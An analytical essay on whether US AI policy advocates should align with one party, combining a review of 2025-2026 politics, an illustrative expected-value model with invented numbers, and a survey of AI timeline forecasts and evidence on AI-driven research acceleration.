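# Should AI policy advocates invest in a lasting party coalition, or only in the next few years?

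## What is the choice facing AI policy advocates?

AI policy advocates are the researchers, campaigners, lobbyists and company staff who try to influence how governments treat artificial intelligence. In the two-party system of the United States, each group has to decide how closely to tie itself to one party. Partisan alignment means shaping proposals, staff, language and money to suit one party, even if this makes the other less receptive. It can bring advocates meetings, government jobs and a role in drafting policy while their chosen party is in office, but it can also shut them out once the other party takes over.

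Whether the trade is worth making depends a good deal on guesses about how long the governing coalition will last and how soon transformative AI will arrive. A governing coalition is the alliance of voters, factions, donors and politicians that lets a party hold power. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy, science or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution, or faster.

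### The end of 2024

Until late 2024 most people in AI policy could leave both guesses vague. Two events within seven weeks changed that.

On November 5, 2024, Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans won both chambers of Congress. Two days later, the Center for AI Policy, a safety lobby group, predicted in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) that Trump would drop most of the executive branch's work on best practices for the AI industry and turn to competition with China. A week after that, Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024) made a similar forecast and added that Trump and a Republican Congress were well placed to set the country's whole approach to AI.

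Then, on December 20, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. Such a model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, so giving it more computation can improve its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that earlier language models had mostly failed. o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by training bigger ones on more data, which is slow and expensive. Now they could also improve results by using more computation to answer each question. Later models far outperform o3, but at the time it persuaded many people that fast progress would continue.

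Leaders of AI companies encouraged the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. TIME reported in January 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AGI to "probably get developed" during Trump's term. OpenAI has defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, though Altman also called it "a very sloppy term". Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both said that AI could outsmart humans by 2026. These men had products to sell, and AI researchers were more cautious. In a survey, more than 2,700 researchers collectively estimated a 10% chance that AI could beat humans at most tasks by 2027. But the belief had spread well beyond chief executives. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Klein described months of calls from laboratory staff and former White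 House officials, who told him that AGI was coming in this presidential term and that the country was not ready. His guest, Ben Buchanan, had been the top AI adviser in the Biden White House.

Trump's term runs from January 2025 to January 2029. After his election, anyone still telling officials that advanced AI was "a few years" away was in effect predicting that it would arrive during his term.

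### "Now or never"

Many AI policy groups were badly placed for this. Some had written their proposals for the Biden administration, and some had leaned left from the start. The field was also so young that few people in it had worked through a change in the party in power. AE Studio, a technology company that researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. More than 98% of respondents described themselves as something other than conservative, according to *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which the company published in November 2024.

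AE Studio had spent the months before the election pitching its ideas to Republican lawmakers, and it urged others to plan for the possibility that Trump would be president when AGI arrived. It argued that keeping AI from disempowering humanity is a conservative aim in the most basic sense, and that beating China would require leading in safety as well as capabilities. One reader replied that any mention of party or ideology would do lasting damage, since an argument built to please one side will put off the other. The reader thought advocates should take good arguments to whoever holds power, without appealing to ideology.

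Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, argued that shorter timelines, the Trump presidency and the new reasoning models, among other developments, had made many existing strategies for governing AI obsolete. Lintz recommended networking with the administration or working in it, and designing proposals to suit Trump's faction. But Lintz also warned against alienating the left in case timelines turned out longer, and gave the Democrats a 70% chance of retaking the House and a 20% chance of retaking the Senate in 2026, with even odds of winning the presidency in 2028. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* was friendlier to the administration, arguing that it could well take on researching, evaluating and, if necessary, mitigating major AI risks. It presented this as an opportunity and said explicitly that it was not a prediction.

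The resulting mood was "now or never". A group had to fit its platform to the Trump administration or risk having no say before the technology arrived. Proposals of every kind began to include a paragraph about securing American leadership or beating China.

### Leicht's question

The phrase "now or never" comes from Anton Leicht, a critic of the rush and a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* introduces him as the author of the newsletter *Threading the Needle*, where he published an essay on May 20, 2025 against what he called political sycophancy.

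In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht supported alliances with Republicans for groups whose ideas already suited the party, for example on national security or economic growth. He objected to groups adopting Republican language when their ideas had no natural fit with the party, such as those working on treaties with China, close oversight of AI laboratories, liability or cooperation with European regulators. He argued that these groups would lose credibility with Republicans who recognized the conversion as insincere, would later damage their standing with Democrats, and would come to judge ideas by what a single Congress might pass.

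Leicht then named two objections to his argument, that the present coalition will stay important long enough to be a good bet and that "only the next few years matter for AI". He rejected the first because he considers the Republican coalition fragile, and the second because he expects much policy to remain unsettled after advanced AI arrives. He conceded that people who expect an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, might be justified in dismissing most of what he wrote. He only asked them how far "learning to speak Republican" would get them in three years.

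One of these replies is a prediction about AI timelines, which are estimates of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the other is about how long a party coalition will last. A person can accept either without the other, though people sometimes conflate them. Timelines may be short or long, and coalitions durable or fragile, so there are four possible positions.

| | Durable coalition | Fragile coalition |
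|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Align with the governing party now and accept the damage with the other. | Take what the present government can deliver quickly, and build nothing that needs it to last. |
| **Long timeline** | Spend years building careers, institutions and trust inside the coalition. | Stay independent, or keep working relationships in both parties. |

Leicht's own position is at the bottom right. The advice in the two top-row cells is nearly the same, because someone who believes that only the next few years count has little reason to care who governs in the 2030s. So a lasting coalition is worth most to people with long timelines, and arguing both that the coalition will last and that AI is near helps an advocate's case less than it might seem.

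"Short timeline" in the table combines two beliefs, that transformative AI will come soon and that decisions made afterward will matter little. Altman expressed the first without the second when he said, according to TIME, that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". "Durable" also combines staying in power with keeping the same position on AI, and a party can do the first without the second. Few people are certain enough to place themselves in a single cell. Someone who gives a 40% chance to a short timeline needs a strategy that does tolerably well in both rows.

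### The people involved

Safety advocates want governments to guard against severe harms from the most capable AI systems, such as a loss of human control. Accelerationists want AI built and adopted quickly, with few new rules. Their main goal in Congress has been preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The state laws they want to override include California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both regulate frontier AI developers.

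The tech right is a largely accelerationist faction within Trump's coalition, made up of investors, executives and officials with roots in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became its best-known figure in government. *The Devil You Know*, an October 2025 essay by Leicht, attributes this small group's influence to the expertise, business connections, economic credibility and campaign money it offers the president. The faction brings hardly any voters, however, so it gets its way mostly on low-salience issues, meaning those that matter little to how people vote. Leicht expected its influence to shrink as AI began to affect jobs, children and electricity bills.

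The populist right brings voters. Its politicians worry about workers, families and the power of large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley is prominent among them, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigns fervently for the cause. In an interview with Blaze Media, Bannon asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal". Safety advocates sometimes find allies among the populists, though the two groups often want different things. Leicht suggests that Sacks attacked safety advocates more often than he attacked populists, who are more hostile to the technology, because there are "no AI safety senators" to offend and the attacks therefore did him no harm within his own party.

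These factions can share a slogan and still want opposite policies. In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Leicht found at least four meanings of "winning the AI race" on the right: military supremacy, diplomatic leverage, export earnings, and the worldwide spread of American models and values. Many on the right agreed that the Biden administration's restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips would help the country win. Sacks then scrapped the restrictions, also in the name of winning. An advocate who promises to help Republicans "win the race" therefore hasn't specified which faction's goals they would support.

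AI companies have their own interests and deal with all these groups. Some also have direct access to the president. Leicht writes that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has influence in the Oval Office that extends well beyond the officials who handle technology.

Accelerationists set up a super PAC called Leading the Future with about $100 million, and a rival group, Public First, supports regulation. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Shortly before the November 2026 elections, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because they faced hostility from both parties' voters. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public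 First, which had an interest in presenting the result this way, called it "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also found that opposition to data centres had helped to shape key races. But Republicans did badly in general that year, so it is hard to isolate the effect of AI.

### The rules they work under

Voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. A president serves for four years, and the Constitution lets no one be elected more than twice, so Trump cannot run in 2028. A group that aligned itself with the Republicans in January 2025 could count on a friendly Congress for only two years, which are nearly over. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that the Democrats took both chambers in November 2026, which means divided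 government for the rest of Trump's term. Lintz had thought that the House would probably change hands and that the Senate probably would not.

To become law, a bill needs a majority in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of the votes in both chambers to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, although certain budget bills are exempt. Neither party has 60 seats, so until January 2029 almost any federal law on AI will need support from both parties and, in practice, Trump's consent.

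An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but the president can use only the powers that the Constitution and existing statutes give him, and a successor can revoke the order with a signature. The 2024 Republican platform, as quoted in the Washington Examiner, promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order" on AI, and Trump did so on his first day. After failing to get preemption through Congress, his administration issued an executive order of its own, number 14365. Leicht (2026) notes in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that even the order's supporters regard it as a stopgap until Congress passes a statute, and that experts dispute whether parts of it are legal. Friends of the administration can therefore most readily obtain an order or an agency decision, which comes quickly but may not last, and so suits advocates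 with short timelines better than those with long ones.

The debate is mostly about the United States because the companies with the most capable models are American, as is Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry depends on. Washington can regulate these companies directly and decide which foreigners may buy from them. Other countries appear in Leicht's essays mainly as customers that hope American export policy will stay open enough for them to buy the best systems. The dilemma also depends on American politics, where two parties replace each other on fixed dates and often undo each other's work. China, the nearest rival in AI, has no competitive national elections. Where several parties usually govern together, as in much of Europe, an advocate's allies may well stay in office after an election that removes the prime minister.

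## When does backing one party pay?

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the bet on a lasting coalition and the bet on the next few years depend on each other. It compares aligning with one party now to staying neutral over three periods: the time up to January 2029, when Trump's term ends; the presidential term from 2029 to 2033; and everything afterward.

### The model

Four quantities describe each period:

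- w is the importance weight, the share of all consequential AI policy decisions that falls in the period. The three weights add up to 1.
- p is the chance that the chosen party holds power.
- g is the gain from aligning: the share of that party's decisions that an aligned advocate can swing and a neutral one can't.
- c is the cross-party penalty: the share of the other party's decisions that a neutral advocate can swing and an aligned one can't.

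The value of aligning, V, is then

V = Σ w [pg − (1 − p)c]

where Σ means adding up the three periods. Inside the brackets, pg is what the advocate can expect to gain from the chosen party, and (1 − p)c is what they can expect to lose with the other one. Staying neutral scores zero, so aligning pays when V is positive. A V of 0.05 means that an aligned advocate swings an extra 5% of all the decisions that matter. Beliefs about timelines enter through w, and beliefs about durability through p.

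Within a single period, aligning breaks even when pg = (1 − p)c. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = c / (g + c)

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the penalty c to the gain g. If they are equal, p* is 0.5 and the advocate should back whichever party is more likely to govern. If the penalty is three times the gain, the party needs a 75% chance of governing before aligning with it is worthwhile.

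Suppose an advocate is considering joining the president's party. Let g be 0.1 until January 2029 and 0.2 afterward, and let c be 0.3 throughout. The early gain is small because late converts get little. Leicht argues that the months after an administration takes office are about the worst time to court it, since many others are doing the same and everyone's motives are obvious. The later gain is larger because years of loyalty should earn more. The penalty exceeds both gains because Leicht also expects "disproportionate" damage with Democrats later. With these numbers, p* is 0.75 until January 2029 and 0.6 afterward.

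### Four cases

In January 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so p starts at 1. For a fragile coalition, I assume p falls to 0.4 for 2029 to 2033 and then settles at 0.5. Before weighting, the brackets equal +0.10 for the present term, −0.10 for the next and −0.05 after that.

An advocate with a short timeline might put 0.8 of the weight on the present term, 0.15 on the next and 0.05 on the rest, which gives V = 0.08 − 0.015 − 0.0025 = 0.0625. With a long timeline, the weights might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives V = 0.02 − 0.04 − 0.02 = −0.04. For a durable coalition, let p be 0.8 in both later periods.

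| | p in the three periods | V with a short timeline | V with a long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile coalition | 1, 0.4, 0.5 | +0.0625 | −0.04 |
| Durable coalition | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Backing one party is therefore worthwhile if either the timeline is short or the coalition is durable. An advocate needs to show only one of these to justify it.

With a short timeline, durability raises V from +0.0625 to +0.10 but doesn't change its sign. Even if the party were certain never to govern again after January 2029, V would be 0.08 − 0.06, or +0.02. Short timelines therefore make durability irrelevant to whether the advocate should align, though it still affects how much the advocate gains. This holds whenever the present term carries more than three quarters of the weight. Below that, later elections can change the decision.

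It works the other way round too. If p stays above the break-even level in every period, every bracket is positive, and no choice of weights can make V negative. (That both durable cases come to exactly 0.10 is an accident of the numbers.)

Because V is a weighted sum, an advocate who is unsure which timeline is right can average the two results, weighting each by how likely its timeline seems. With a fragile coalition, aligning breaks even at about a 39% chance of the short timeline. At 40%, V is +0.001, which is effectively zero, and a slightly smaller gain or larger penalty would make aligning the worse choice.

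This assumes that aligning with a party gains something. Leicht thinks opportunists will most likely fail to move Republicans and still seem so right-wing that Democrats reject them. In that case g is zero and p* is 1, so aligning isn't worthwhile even if timelines are short, because nobody believes the advocates have converted.

### When the other party holds Congress

A p of 1 fit Washington in January 2025, but it won't from January 3, 2027, when Democratic majorities take over Congress. *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they will have at least 54 seats in the Senate. Trump's party will then control only the executive branch.

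Let a be the share of consequential decisions that the executive makes alone, and suppose that the Democrats in Congress control the rest. In the first period a takes the place of p, and the bracket becomes 0.1a − 0.3(1 − a), or 0.4a − 0.3. Under the short-timeline weights and a fragile coalition,

V = 0.8(0.4a − 0.3) − 0.0175 = 0.32a − 0.2575

which is positive only if a exceeds about 0.80. An advocate who is sure that only the next two years matter should therefore still not join the president's party unless the executive makes more than four fifths of the decisions, weighted by importance. Durability also starts to matter again. With a durable coalition the threshold falls to about 0.69, so if a is somewhere between 0.69 and 0.80, the choice turns on elections that short timelines were supposed to make irrelevant.

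An advocate deciding in January 2025 faced a lower threshold. If they foresaw the loss of Congress halfway through the term and thought both halves equally important, they needed *a* to be only about 0.61 for the second half.

Over the past two years *a* has probably been high. Congress had rejected preemption twice by December 2025, and the administration was turning to executive action, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes AI policy as having "largely been dictated from the White House down". For example, the administration took three steps that didn't need a vote in Congress. It canceled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, and in September 2026 it had technology leaders sign a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). In June the Commerce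 Department also put export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, which Fortune (2026) called the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

But Congress may not stay so passive. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects it to pass a bill in the first months of 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing. One such statute could matter more than a series of orders.

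Some decisions depend on both branches. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill has to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. On a bill that needs both the White House and Congress, an aligned advocate gains 0.1 with the first and loses 0.3 with the second, so the net loss is 0.2 rather than the 0.3 from Congress alone. Counting all legislation this way lowers the threshold for *a* from 0.80 to about 0.74, which is still high.

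### The value of waiting

The formula compares aligning now with never aligning. But a neutral advocate can also wait to see who wins in 2028 and choose then, whereas an advocate who has spent four years as a Republican ally can't easily become neutral again.

Economists call the value of this freedom quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974. The OECD describes it as the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the commitment is hard to undo, the outcome is uncertain and waiting will bring new information. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) discusses how it relates to a similar idea about business investment, which rests on the same conditions. The economist Pindyck describes a firm that builds a factory it can't resell as "killing"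 its option to wait. He found that under even moderate uncertainty, such a firm should build much less capacity than it would if it could reverse the investment.

Partisan alignment meets all three conditions, at least in part, and the model can be used to estimate the value of waiting. Suppose an advocate with a long timeline and a fragile coalition stays neutral until January 2029, then joins whichever party has won. A late convert gains only 0.1, but gains it with the winning party, which contributes 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.04 (ignoring the next midterms). Afterward that party has an even chance of holding power, which contributes −0.02. The total is +0.02, compared with −0.04 for aligning today and zero for never aligning. With a short timeline, waiting yields +0.0125 and aligning at once yields +0.0625, because most of the decisions have been made by the time the advocate knows who won. The short-timeline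 figures assume that the president's party still controls Congress.

Congressional Democrats recently made a bet of this kind. Before the midterms, Semafor reported that many of them would rather delay an AI deal until after the election, when they could claim more of the credit. Leicht had predicted this at the start of the year, reasoning that they could probably get better terms from the next Congress on any law they could pass then. Democrats now have the majorities to seek those terms, but Leicht expects the opportunity for legislation to close around late 2027, when the presidential primaries give politicians a reason to campaign on AI instead of reaching a deal.

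Some groups avoid the choice by funding both parties. Gage (2026) notes in *The AI Factions* that the Leading the Future network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. A month before the election, Gold (2026) described in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* industry leaders who had just been warmly welcomed at the White House and were bracing for a Democratic Congress.

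*Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) models interest groups that offer money to one or both of two parties in return for policy. The party more likely to win a majority does more for the donors, and there is no penalty for dealing with both. But the groups bargain only over issues on which the parties have no fixed position. Donations don't change the parties' platforms on the other issues, which Grossman and Helpman call ideological. Giving to both parties therefore makes sense while AI is still open to bargaining. This approach is also easier for a donor with two committees than for a small research group with one public voice.

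### Assumptions that may not hold

The formula assumes that a party in power still wants what it wanted when the advocate joined. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes a month in which the White House kept changing course. Trump first delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten the American lead over China. A few weeks later he issued a more limited order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration then imposed export controls on Anthropic, which critics called licensing in all but name. AI investors and executives had donated heavily to Trump, hoping to be left alone. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that his improvised oversight did more damage than anything Biden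 had proposed. By autumn the administration was again asking companies to police themselves, but for part of the year the donors had faced a policy they hated despite having backed the winner.

One way to allow for this is to multiply g by the chance that the party keeps its position. In the later periods of the durable case, aligning then breaks even at a chance of 37.5%, so it can be worthwhile even if the party is more likely than not to change its position. This calculation assumes that a change of position can at worst reduce the gain to zero, but the executives were describing a negative g.

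Staying neutral may also hurt an advocate. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) connects Anthropic's troubles with its decision not to court the administration as other technology firms had. If a neutral advocate loses 0.1 with the governing party, then g for the present term is 0.2, and V for a long timeline and a fragile coalition improves from −0.04 to −0.02. I would not read too much into one company's case, though, because OpenAI also held back the wide release of a model that month at the government's request.

 

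The penalty may also start earlier than the formula assumes. The formula counts c only while the other party governs, but parties write their platforms while in opposition. Leicht pointed out in 2025 that Democrats were looking for a technology policy to counter Trump's, and that a group busy aligning with Republicans could lose its chance to shape it.

AI can also change who wins, so p and w are related. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their choice. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called them a crucial or major factor. Both can be right, since an issue can affect someone's vote without being the most important one. Hashim judges that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

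If that changes, multiplying average weights by average chances will mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to dominate politics by 2029 or to remain a minor issue. If it dominates, the 2029 to 2033 term accounts for 0.6 of all consequential decisions, and the president's party, which voters blame for the technology, has a 0.3 chance of power. If it remains minor, the figures are 0.2 and 0.5. The average weight and the average chance are both still 0.4, as in the long-timeline case, but the term now contributes −0.05 instead of −0.04, because the party is less likely to hold power when the term includes more of the consequential decisions.

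Finally, influence takes years to build, which is why Leicht asked advocates with short timelines how much they could achieve with Republicans in three years. Suppose g grows steadily from zero to 0.2 over four years. An advocate who started in January 2025 averages 0.1 over Trump's term, as in the cases above. One who starts in January 2027 averages 0.05 over the remaining two years. If Democrats run Congress, the timeline is short and the later periods are unchanged, aligning is worthwhile for the newcomer only if the executive makes more than about 92% of the decisions that matter.

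## Which AI timeline should advocates plan for?

To set the importance weights in the model, most advocates would start with a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The many forecasters disagree about the date and mean different things by "advanced AI", so a year is of little use without the milestone it refers to.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI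 able to outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but many safety advocates are trying to bring one about.

When the group extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste (roughly, its skill at choosing which experiments to run), it got July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does pointed to late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains pointed to mid-2028. The group's main model gave February 2027 when the group kept only the runs that matched the latest evidence of a speed-up. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, and the group has no firm explanation for why that estimate was so low.

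Their dates have also moved a lot within the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly. At that point Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave even odds to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November all of them expected one in 2027. Someone who commits to a party for four years based on such a forecast should expect the forecast to change several times in that period.

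Other forecasters expect slower progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. Ege Erdil, a prominent proponent of long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

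| Forecast | What arrives | When | Term in which the midpoint falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers worth more than the best human ones | Probably 2027 | Trump's |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trump's or the next |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 | 2029–2033 |
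| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the pace of progress | Median 2038 | 2037–2041 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | 2045–2049 |

The surveys of AI researchers are now less useful. Researchers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, but that was in a 2023 survey, before reasoning models. Their timelines had already shortened by about 30% in the year before that survey. Laboratories rarely publish probabilities. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI comparable to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. His forecast covers only research, not when AI will transform anything else.

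A midpoint also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. In March, Ord broke down by presidential term Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probabilities were 28% for Trump's term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. So Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought Trump would more likely than not leave office first. Ord's own distribution is even wider, with 80% of the probability between three and 100 years away.

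In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project also expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the leap that the scenario placed in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the next president would be inaugurated during that period.

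### Is progress speeding up?

Whether the dates before 2029 are plausible depends largely on whether AI is already accelerating AI research. The main influence on the November forecast was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems and was given a high level of access by Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8.

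Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a rival interpretation based only on public data. It points out that OpenAI's progress on a general index of AI capabilities also doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025. If reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, gave each company a single doubling at a different time, the Anthropic figures need not show AI improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also places an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four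 measures showed none. A one-off gain of this kind makes progress faster but gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) points the other way. In October, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in its recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Both statements can be true, since AI may do much useful work on its successors while the remaining human steps, or the supply of computation, keep the overall pace unchanged. But outsiders are left unsure which statement to plan around, and Kavukcuoglu made his while explaining a commercial success.

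The next figures came from OpenAI and covered pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

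There are several reasons to be careful with this ratio. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the stalled years also lowered the earlier rate, which inflates the ratio. The data fit this explanation reasonably well, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Mowshowitz still takes the figures as further evidence of acceleration. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the text sample is small.

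Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. So capabilities can rise while loss stays flat, and loss may now be falling faster than capabilities are rising. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no matching break in the trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

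On balance, the evidence supports faster progress in 2026 than before, but the evidence that AI is the cause is weaker. During 2027, both curves should flatten back toward a steady slope if OpenAI was catching up and Anthropic had a one-off gain, but they should keep getting steeper if AI is driving the improvement. An advocate who can delay an irreversible decision for a year will therefore have much better information and can still make it before the 2028 election.

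### From dates to weights

Even if advocates knew exactly when advanced AI would arrive, they would still have to judge how much the decisions made in each year matter. People make consequential decisions about AI both before and after it arrives, and they have probably made some already. An essay in the newsletter Multiplier proposes that people use the timeline of the most important decisions by default, and treat those decisions as spread over many years rather than facing a single deadline.

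According to the essay, Greenblatt agreed in a conversation that roughly 15% of "decision importance" falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. This distribution is noticeably later than his forecasts for the technology. He gives a 25% chance of automated AI research by September 2028 but assigns only 15% of the importance to the years before 2029.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI research is automated before 2029. If it is, 45% of the decisions that matter fall before 2029, because much of the work of governing the new systems comes later. If it isn't, only 5% do. The weight on the present term is then 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.15. Early automation raises that weight only to the extent that it moves decisions into the present term.

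Greenblatt's figures can go straight into the model. With a fragile coalition and a Republican Congress, the unweighted values for the three periods were +0.10, −0.10 and −0.05. So

V = 0.15 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.10 − 0.60 × 0.05 = −0.04

This happens to equal the earlier result for a long timeline, although Greenblatt's timelines are short by most people's standards. If the later weights keep the same proportions, aligning would break even once the present term had about 39% of the total weight. With a Democratic Congress and an executive that makes four fifths of the consequential decisions, that share would be about 76%.

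If the AI Futures Project is right, and the chance of arrival before 2029 in the invented example is 60% instead of 25%, the weight on the present term rises from 15% to 29%. That is still below the 39% needed to justify the partisan bet. Reaching 39% would require more than 60% of the decisions in the early-arrival case to fall before January 2029. Someone can therefore accept very short timelines and still reject the partisan bet, unless they also believe that policy largely stops mattering soon after the technology arrives.

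### The case for acting as if AI will come early

The weights so far reflect only how important each decision is. But an advocate may be able to do more good on some timelines than on others, and this could change the weights a lot. Leverage is the usual term for how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct.

Greenblatt thinks leverage is higher if AI arrives soon, partly because few people will have worked on its risks by then. One more person makes a larger difference if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2040, when world leaders will have had time to take an interest and existing projects will have had time to produce results.

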